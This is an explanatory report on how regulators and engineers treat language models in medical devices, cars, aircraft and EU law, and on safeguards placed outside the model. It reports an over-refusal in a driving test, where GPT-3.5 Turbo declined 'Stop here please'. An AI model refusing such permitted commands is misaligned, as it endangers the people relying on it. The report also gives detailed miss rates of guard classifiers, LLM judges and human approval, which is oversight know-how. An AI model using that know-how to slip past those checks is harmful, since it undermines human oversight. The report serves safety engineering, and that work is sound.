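The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the US. It looks at what a product is for, regardless of the technology it uses, and says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". GenAI, or *generative AI*, is AI that produces content such as text or images, and includes language models.

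Some software for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One factor the FDA considers is how far a health professional can independently evaluate the output before acting on it, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots also fall outside the agency's oversight at present, even though many people ask them for medical advice.

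Public statements conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses a language model. UpDoc (2026), a California company, announced that it had obtained clearance for the first medical software that uses patient-facing language models. But after the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative.

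The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry confirms that UpDoc was cleared on 23 December 2025 and lists it as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes voice and text conversations with patients but does not mention a language model.

Both statements could be true. The FDA's definition covers only devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device’s output or functionality", according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose, and the software calculates each instruction from those settings. If the language model only collects readings and passes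 on the result, the FDA may not regard it as integral, though this is a guess because the agency hasn't explained its count. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA has said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain such models, which would clear up cases like this one.

UpDoc's design greatly reduces its reliance on refusals. If a patient asks the app to double his insulin and the language model fails to decline, it may still say something dangerous, but it shouldn't be able to change the calculated dose or the clinician's maximum. Any later change to the software must keep the dosing logic deterministic. The company submitted usability studies, software tests and a risk analysis, and the FDA lists clinical studies as not applicable. The summary contains no figure for missed refusals, so the clearance isn't evidence that the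 FDA has accepted refusal as a safeguard.

Other generative products are at earlier stages. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. This status helps companies through development and review but isn't permission to sell. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. According to MedTech Dive, participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Before the FDA has completed an ordinary review, a caller may therefore depend on how the agent responds to a dangerous request.

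### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's discussion paper shows how the agency might assess medical devices that use generative AI in future. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The most detailed account of the paper is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

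The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how bad a wrong output could be. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rate low and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin would rate high, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" at the end wouldn't lower the rating. Instructions for crushing a morphine tablet would presumably rate closer to the insulin advice.

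Makers would then test the device on up to ten elements, chosen to suit its use and risk. Half of them relate to the failures described in earlier sections. The last column is an interpretation of what they mean for language models in safety-critical use.

| Proposed element | What testers would look for | Failures it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and escalation | Too little or too much urgency as a case develops | Missing or needless hand-overs |
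| Scope and boundaries | Drift outside the device's purpose, including in long conversations | Missed refusals and over-refusals |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts | Missing abstentions |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Different results after repetition, rewording or reordering | Flips |
| Performance in subgroups | Worse results with some dialects, accents or literacy levels | Failures that an average would hide |

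Over-refusal would count as a failure. The tests would apply to the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not to the underlying model alone, so the developer's refusal scores for a 16-bit model could not replace tests of a product that contains a 4-bit build. LLM judges could label the replies if they met the same standards of independence as human experts.

Makers would set their acceptance criteria before testing, but they and the FDA would still have to agree on how many missed refusals are too many. After these tests, a maker would confirm performance under more realistic conditions, either by running the device on past patients' data, by doing a prospective clinical study, or by something in between. The FDA might not require a prospective study in every case.

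The most contentious idea is that the agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the model changes and catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

Monitoring can reveal drift when the deterioration is large, but it is poor at catching rare failures. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 73 dangerous answers a year and clinicians review a random 5% of all requests. They would see about four of those answers, each after the nurse had received it. Patients would remain at risk while the evidence accumulated.

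Many medical device makers also build on another company's model, and that company may influence how the model refuses, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). According to the FDA, its advisory committee on digital health recommended in November 2024 that makers report repeatability, error rates and stress-test results before sale, but noted that this might be hard for a device with a third-party model.

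As a remedy, the discussion paper suggests that developers voluntarily create a confidential file describing the model's safeguards, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing trade secrets. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a large AI company seems unlikely to take part unless its customers insist.

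The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. Patients, providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, so companies will have to wait for firm requirements.

### Medical devices in the EU and the UK

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, a risk analysis and a plan for monitoring the device in use. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs this certificate too.

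Products built on language models can pass this process. Prof. Valmed, a German system that answers clinicians' questions from vetted medical sources, is certified as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. The certification covers the product for its stated purpose, not the underlying model, so another company couldn't use it to show that the same model's refusals are reliable in a different product.

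The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been testing its rules on real products in a programme called the AI Airlock. The pilot, which began in 2024, included a Philips tool that summarises radiology findings and an AutoMedica assistant that answers questions from clinical guidelines. It identified three difficulties for manufacturers: detecting invented content, explaining outputs to users and monitoring a device after its release. For the hospital's assistant, explaining outputs would include telling a nurse why it declined a request. The Airlock is for trying out methods of regulation, and taking part doesn't mean a product has been approved.

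### Cars

European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In both cases, engineers use voluntary standards to argue that a design is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 21448 by addressing AI in the safety-related electronics of production vehicles. It would apply to a language model that controlled steering or braking.

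However, the document offers little guidance on refusals. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that it devotes only a few short sections to *value alignment*, which it defines as AI behaviour in line with human values and the system's expected intent. Its suggestions include adversarial tests, an ethical framework and further training. A carmaker that buys access to a closed model can't see the training data and has little control over how the model learned to refuse. It may have to rely on instructions in the system prompt, a method that nobody has shown to work in safety-critical driving.

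Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system, on a computer. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, and a language model picks a script, such as "stop" or "change lane left", for the car to carry out. The researchers tested each of four models with 30 spoken commands, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park.

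At the junction, GPT-3.5 Turbo apologized and refused when told "Stop here please", while the other three models chose to stop. On the road, this over-refusal would have been a dangerous error because the car would have kept moving.

The speech recogniser caused other problems. During the Claude Opus 4.5 run, it returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose the left lane. During the GPT-5.2 run, it turned a request to park near the exit into a sentence in Welsh. The model still chose the correct script, perhaps because its instructions already included information about the car park. In both cases it would have been safer for the model to abstain and ask the driver to repeat the command.

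Delay was a more consistent problem:

| Model | Average time from speech to script | Longest time | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 108 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average time, 110 metres in Claude's, and over three kilometres in Gemini's slowest case. The last column is less informative because the keyword rule isn't a reliable standard; for example, it responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane.

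Feakins and colleagues rightly present these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Only one of the 120 replies was a refusal, it came from a model that was already old, and nobody repeated the command to see whether the model would refuse again. The researchers also spoke each command afresh for each model, so some models received worse transcripts than others. Still, one example is enough to show that a safety argument for voice control has to cover over-refusals. They conclude that slow responses, refusals and speech errors remain decisive barriers to using language models for critical driving functions.

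### Aircraft

In November 2025 EASA, the EU aviation safety agency that certifies aircraft designs, opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system works, control the quality of its training data, show that the trained model meets its requirements and consider how people will work with the system. The proposal focuses on supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and it doesn't provide a worked-out route for generative models.

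Engineers need a more detailed process, and two standards bodies, SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing one together since 2019. The document, designated both SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, was still a draft at the end of 2025. The planned first version covers models that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed in service.

A language model's weights can stay fixed too, but it is trained mostly by predicting text from an enormous general collection. The draft expects developers to trace training data to the requirements of a particular aircraft function, and nobody could do that for such a collection. Generative models are therefore outside the first version's scope. An airline might still use one to search maintenance manuals, but an aircraft developer who wanted to rely on a model's refusal in flight would have no recognised method for showing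 that it works.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries, and most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. The Act lists some high-risk uses, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity and systems that triage emergency patients. AI is also high-risk in products that already need an independent assessment under EU law, which include many medical devices. A medication assistant that needs a notified body's certificate would normally be high-risk.

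The EU AI Act classes cars and aircraft as high-risk, but most of its requirements don't apply to them directly. The EU has to work those requirements into its vehicle and aviation rules instead, and EASA's proposal is partly meant to do this for aviation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar approach for medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating refusals, though it doesn't mention them. It requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle". In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

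The Act sets no numerical limit, because the appropriate level depends on the purpose. For the hospital's assistant, a useful declaration would give the missed-refusal and over-refusal rates separately, with confidence limits, the mix of requests in the test and the exact configuration. A single accuracy score could hide both kinds of error. If 1% of requests should be declined, an assistant that never refuses is still 99% accurate in deciding whether to refuse.

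The word "consistently" could matter here, because a model that flips on dangerous requests is hard to call consistent. But a regulator could also read the requirement as applying to average performance over the years, and a stable 1% failure rate might then satisfy it. The Act doesn't settle which reading is correct, and the second would do little to protect a nurse who receives one of the wrong answers.

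Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to give companies that build on their models documentation about what those models can and can't do. Most developers of open models are exempt. A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it itself might therefore have no legal right to the safety information it needs, even if it takes on a provider's duties by putting its own high-risk system into service.

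*Harmonised standards* are supposed to turn Article 15 into tests that engineers can run. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law, but only after the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards, including a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and no standard had been listed by November 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

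The EU has since postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Device law still applies, so a manufacturer has to control the risk of dangerous answers, but it will have no common European test for how reliable a model's answers must be until the duties apply.

### The rules compared

| Field | Who decides | Evidence | Language models | What follows for refusals |
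|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | The operator, under its industry's rules | Tests away from the live plant, monitoring, a non-AI fallback | Voluntary guidance discourages them for safety decisions and accepts business uses | Operators shouldn't count them as a safety function |
| Medical devices, US | FDA | Evidence to suit the risk; tests of the finished device under discussion | Allowed in principle; the FDA and UpDoc disagree on whether one is authorised | Missed refusals and over-refusals would both count under the proposal |
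| Medical devices, EU | Notified bodies | Clinical evaluation, risk analysis, monitoring | Allowed; Prof. Valmed has a certificate | The manufacturer has to justify relying on them |
| Medical devices, UK | MHRA and approved bodies | Device rules; new methods on trial in the AI Airlock | Allowed in principle | No specific test yet |
| Cars | Approval authorities in Europe, manufacturers in the US | Safety arguments based on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | In scope, with little specific guidance | A refusal to stop is itself a hazard |
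| Aircraft, EU | EASA | Proposed controls on data, training and human use | Outside the first version of ARP6983/ED-324 | No recognised way to show that they work |
| High-risk AI, EU | Providers, with notified bodies for many products | Declared accuracy, robustness and consistency | Allowed | No numerical limit; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

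## Safeguards outside the model

Like UpDoc, which leaves insulin doses to conventional software, other organisations can put a safeguard between a model's reply and the harm it might cause. There are four common kinds:

| Safeguard | What goes in | What it checks | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit or interlock | A drug, a dose, a machine setting | Whether the values stay within set limits | Blocks the action | Dangers that nobody wrote a limit for |
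| Separate classifier | The request, the reply or both | Whether the text looks harmful | Blocks or flags the text | Unfamiliar dangers, and harmless text that sounds dangerous |
| Backup controller | Measurements from the machine | Whether the backup could still make the machine safe | Takes over control | Conditions its designers didn't assume |
| Human approval | A proposed action and the facts of the case | Whether the action is right in this case | Approves, changes or rejects it | Habit, haste and misplaced trust |

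### Fixed limits and interlocks

An *interlock* prevents an action until some condition holds, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. The imaginary hospital could build one in ordinary software. Before a reply reached the nurse's screen, a program would check every dose against the maximum for that drug and every tablet against a do-not-crush list. If the reply failed either check, the program would withhold it. Engineers can review such a program line by line, and compressing the model or raising its temperature doesn't change the checks.

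The program covers only the dangers its designers foresaw. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with damaged kidneys or someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. The hospital could add rules for both cases, but each new rule needs reliable data about the patient, and the rules will always miss some rare combinations.

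Fixed rules can do badly on unfamiliar material. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that search AI agents' actions for dangerous patterns, such as a command to delete a database. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or patch them. In a third collection, mostly about cloud services the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%).

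### Classifiers on requests and replies

A classifier can catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, because it learns from examples. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 *guard models*, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On requests, the best-balanced model, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe requests and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. On final replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% of unsafe replies and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Most of the other models made one kind of error much more often than the other.

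Many of the unsafe requests in that test were deliberately disguised, so a guard model might miss fewer unsafe requests from honest nurses. False alarms are the bigger problem for the hospital. At a false-alarm rate of 9.1%, the guard model would block about 180 of the day's 1,980 legitimate requests, but only about 18 unsafe ones. A pharmacist who spent three minutes on each false alarm would need nine hours a day.

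Training a model for the specific safety check helps a lot. Khosravi and colleagues built 5,001 invented prescriptions with patient profiles and asked models whether each prescription was safe for the patient. Without extra training, ShieldGemma-9B caught 93.4% of the unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 60.9% of the safe ones. Qwen3-14B, after training to check the patient's details against each type of risk, caught 96.0% and flagged 7.2% on drugs that were absent from its training. Claude generated the cases from drug references, and medical students checked about a tenth of them, so real cases may well be harder to judge.

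A classifier usually produces a score and blocks anything above a threshold, so its operator can adjust the threshold to trade misses against false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a calibrated classifier cut false alarms from 35.7% to 0.4% and misses from 15.5% to 1.6%, but the benchmark was small and created by the classifier's developers.

Some classifiers read the language model's activations, and a threshold that suited one version of the model may not suit the next. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a classifier as damaged if an update at least doubles its false alarms or at least halves them. A drop in false alarms can mean that the classifier now blocks too little.

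### A simpler controller that takes over

Where a language model influences a moving machine, engineers can use the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this design as a capable but untrusted controller that normally runs the machine, a simple and safe controller as a backup, and a monitor that switches between them.

Suppose a warehouse robot follows a route that a language model planned. It moves at up to 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is

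2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres.

If the monitor checks the robot's position ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes while the nearest obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away. It doesn't have to evaluate the language model's plan.

This guarantee depends on the brakes working as assumed. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the monitor would switch to the backup too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that engineers can establish the backup's safety only within an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions they have analysed.

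A very cautious envelope is safe but makes the monitor interrupt the better controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce these unnecessary interruptions by letting a mobile robot choose among several backup controllers as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned, unverified controller was driving.

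The hospital's assistant only writes text, so a backup controller would have nothing to take over. The method might suit an infusion pump whose rate a language model adjusts, with the doctor's last approved rate as the backup. But a patient's response to a drug is much harder to calculate than a braking distance, so the guarantee would be weaker.

### Human approval

A person can notice things that no program received, such as a patient who looks much worse than the record suggests. The person is less certain to notice a bad recommendation.

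Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%). When they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small and the test took place in quiet conditions, but the result suggests that a nurse is more likely to follow bad instructions for crushing medication if a reference appears underneath.

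Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contrary information *automation bias*. Its measured size varies enormously:

- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts overturned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so the rate after wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent but seemed to make the errors larger.
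- *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study from 2025, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.
- *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When the suggested rating of a mammogram was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had built up trust by making the first ten suggestions correct.

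Repetition makes human approval even less reliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask users by default before it ran commands, and they approved 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But when the company inserted dangerous commands into sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of them, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while a classifier caught 89%.

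Anthropic benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, and its classifier also makes mistakes. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, cites Anthropic's figures of a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate. It found a higher miss rate in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's warning that the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

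Careful review needs a better design than a stream of approval buttons. One well-supported method is to ask people for their own decision before they see the machine's, which reduces over-reliance according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice. The hospital could have a pharmacist record an answer first for a short list of high-risk drugs. Doing this for all 2,000 requests a day would take far too long, and pharmacists would probably start approving out of habit again.

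### What a second layer adds

If 1% of its refusals fail, the hospital's assistant gives 73 dangerous answers a year. Suppose that the program with the dose limits and the list of uncrushable tablets (the dose-limit check, for short) misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, the number that reach a nurse is

73 × 0.05 = 3.65.

This multiplication assumes that an answer that got past the model's refusal is no harder for the check to catch than any other dangerous answer. A *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause defeats two or more safeguards at once, breaks that assumption. If the speech recogniser drops the word "slow-release", the model answers as if the tablet were ordinary, and the check, which relies on the same transcript, finds nothing wrong.

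Suppose that 10% of the missed refusals also defeat the check for a shared reason like this one. The check stops none of those 7.3 answers, and it still misses 5% of the other 65.7:

7.3 + 65.7 × 0.05 = 10.6.

Reliability engineers call the 10% a *beta factor*. The table shows how many dangerous answers reach a nurse each year for different beta factors, with the original check and with a much better one.

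| Missed refusals that also defeat the check | Check misses 5% of the rest | Check misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 24.5 | 22.4 |

If no failures have a shared cause, the better check prevents four-fifths of the remaining dangerous answers. At a beta factor of 10%, it prevents only a quarter of them, and the hospital would gain more by removing the shared cause, for instance by having the check take the tablet's name from the patient's electronic prescription instead of the transcript.

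The nurse's review is another safeguard. If nurses acted on bad advice as often as the clinicians in the Kenyan clinics, about six of the 10.6 answers would affect a patient. But a nurse who knows about the dose-limit check may assume that anything on her screen has passed it and look less carefully. In that case, her review isn't independent either.

### Why two language models can miss the same danger

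Instead of writing rules, the hospital might ask a second language model to check the first one's replies. Yang's study is a direct test of this idea, because four language models judged the same agent actions as the 174 rules. These are the results for two pairs of safeguards on the 560 actions that they should have blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
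|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

*n* = ln(share that both miss) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the two individual miss rates. The rules with Claude Opus count as 2.06 layers, about what independence would give. The two Claude models count as only 1.32.

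The two Claude models each missed 59 actions, 29 of which were the same, so when one model failed, the other also failed about half the time. If a second model at the hospital overlapped with the assistant as much, it would let through about 36 of the 73 dangerous answers, whereas multiplying the two failure rates gives about eight. Commands to computers differ from questions about medication, so the 36 only illustrates how far off the multiplication could be.

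A second model can add much less than a full layer of protection even when it comes from another company. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together counted as 1.26 layers under a slightly stricter definition of a miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the formula used earlier for repeated replies, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges.

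One reason is that some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee, whom Yang cites, showed that differences in difficulty alone can make separately written programs fail together. In Yang's data, difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the extra shared failures, depending on the measure.

Two models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. For example, both may lack the fact that MST means a slow-release tablet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A better second model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may coincide with the first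 model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judging model and found that it made mistakes in the same places as language models. The paper suggests overly literal reading and shared training as possible causes but can't separate them.

The evidence for fixed rules also has limits. Yang found no link between the rules' failures and the models' but couldn't prove that they were independent. Their failures coincided more often on another team's collection, where every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions. No one tried to evade the safeguards, as an attacker who knew the rules could. The hospital still has good reason to choose a dose-limit check over a second language model, as long as someone keeps the check's tables complete.

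### What the nurse needs after a refusal

When an assistant correctly declines to tell a nurse how to crush a morphine tablet, she still has a patient in pain who can't swallow. A bare "I can't help with that" may lead her to rephrase the question until she gets an answer. A useful refusal includes the reason, how to reach someone who can decide, how long to keep trying, and what to do if nobody responds.

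In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) measured how often models give a reason when they refuse. They gave eight models 322 requests that plainly violated international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. They then added a system prompt that listed acts forbidden by humanitarian and human rights law and told the model to mention the law where relevant.

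| Model | Refused | Refused with an explanation | With an explanation after the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 24.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |

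A model with a high refusal rate can still give poor explanations, but adding one instruction can improve them a great deal without retraining. The instruction also seems to have reduced over-refusals in at least one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from answering 65.5% of harmless requests to 94.4%.

These models are now old, each request was a single blunt prompt, and three LLM judges labelled the replies. Mavi and colleagues argue that an explanation builds trust and discourages rephrasing, but they didn't measure how people respond to one. For the hospital, the more practical benefit is that an explanation lets the nurse correct the assistant's mistake. If the assistant explains that it declined because the tablet is slow-release, a nurse holding an ordinary one can see that it misunderstood her. A reply that includes an explanation can still be unsafe. Some models in the study objected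 to a request for weapons code but still wrote part of it.

Safeguards outside the model also need to give reasons when they block something. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guard models that answer blocked medical queries with a standard refusal, and found that this made the replies less clinically helpful. A fixed check can do better because it can report a specific reason. In *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates language models' advice for industrial plants, an independent program reports the first check that the advice failed. The hospital's program could similarly display "above the maximum dose for this patient's weight".

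Referrals for human review must reach someone who is on duty. In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all 47, but rises to 9.8% if nobody is there to review them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in clinics, sends unsafe or uncertain outputs to suitable staff and records their decisions. Those records would also show the hospital how often referrals go unanswered.

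The time limit depends on the patient. If a patient needs a drug within ten minutes and the fallback takes four, the nurse can spend at most six minutes on the assistant and the pharmacist together. The system should start timing at her first question, because she may spend two minutes rephrasing it. When the six minutes are up, the system should call the doctor and show the fallback, such as a page of dosing instructions that the pharmacy approved in advance.

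### When stopping is unsafe

A factory robot is the easy case because it can stop when a safeguard rejects its next movement. It can wait an hour for an engineer, and the main consequence is lost production. Its designers only have to make sure that stopping doesn't itself cause harm, for example by making the robot drop a heavy part.

If a pump is delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, switching it off could kill the patient within minutes. So when the pump rejects a new rate, it should continue at the last rate a doctor approved and sound an alarm. This is safe only for a while, because the patient's condition may change.

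An aircraft's fallback system has to keep it flying. A simple autopilot might hold height and heading while the pilots take over, but it also has to leave them enough fuel to reach a runway. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in road vehicles, where most run-time safeguards check for immediate dangers such as collisions but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey within its remaining budget.

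Even a two-minute wait for a pharmacist could be too long for a medic whose patient's throat is closing. The hospital should display its approved adrenaline instructions as soon as anyone reports a severe allergic reaction, whether or not the assistant refuses to answer.

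## How much a safety case may rely on refusals

Once the hospital has chosen its safeguards, someone has to write a safety case arguing that together they make the assistant safe enough for the ward. The writer has to decide how much *credit* the model's refusals deserve, meaning how much risk reduction to attribute to them.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries have followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

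The hospital might claim that its assistant declines at least 99% of requests to crush slow-release tablets. The evidence could be 299 test requests, all of which the assistant declined. The argument would be that the requests resemble those on the ward, that the tests used the same configuration as the nurses, that a pharmacist labelled the replies, and that a failure rate above 1% would probably have produced at least one missed refusal.

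It's easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan found a published AI framework that goes directly from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, so a reader has to guess why those results would justify so broad a claim.

A *defeater* is a doubt that could overturn a claim. Suppose the testers typed all 299 requests, but nurses speak to the assistant. The test results are correct, but the claim may be false. The hospital can repeat the test with recorded speech or limit the claim to typed requests. Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that a finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no such doubt can overturn it, and that people should argue against it before anyone relies on it.

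They also describe a spectrum of how much credit a safety case gives the AI component, from relying on it fully to assuming nothing good about it and relying on the equipment around it instead. They don't give a rule for refusals, so the three treatments below are inferences from wider views about AI.

Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one dangerous answer a year to reach a nurse. The assistant has handled 2,995 realistic demands without a missed refusal, which puts the upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. The table shows what the safety case would have to assume about the ward's 7,300 demands a year. The entry for conditional credit is based on 40% of those demands meeting the conditions.

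| Credit for refusals | Missed refusals assumed each year | Share of dangerous answers that other safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,300 | Less than 1 in 7,300 |
| Measured | 7.3 | Less than 1 in 7.3 |
| Conditional | 2.9 within the conditions, and all 4,380 demands outside them | About 1 in 3, if the outside requests never reach the model |

### No credit

Bloomfield and Rushby favour giving AI little or no credit in a safety case, much as engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin. The protections that developers train into a language model depend on the same internal picture of the situation as the rest of the model, so if the model misreads a request, it will probably misjudge the danger too. These protections may well help, but in Bloomfield and Rushby's view their benefit "cannot be assured". Their point is about internal guardrails in general,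 but it also applies to refusals. The CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance for industrial plants supports the same treatment.

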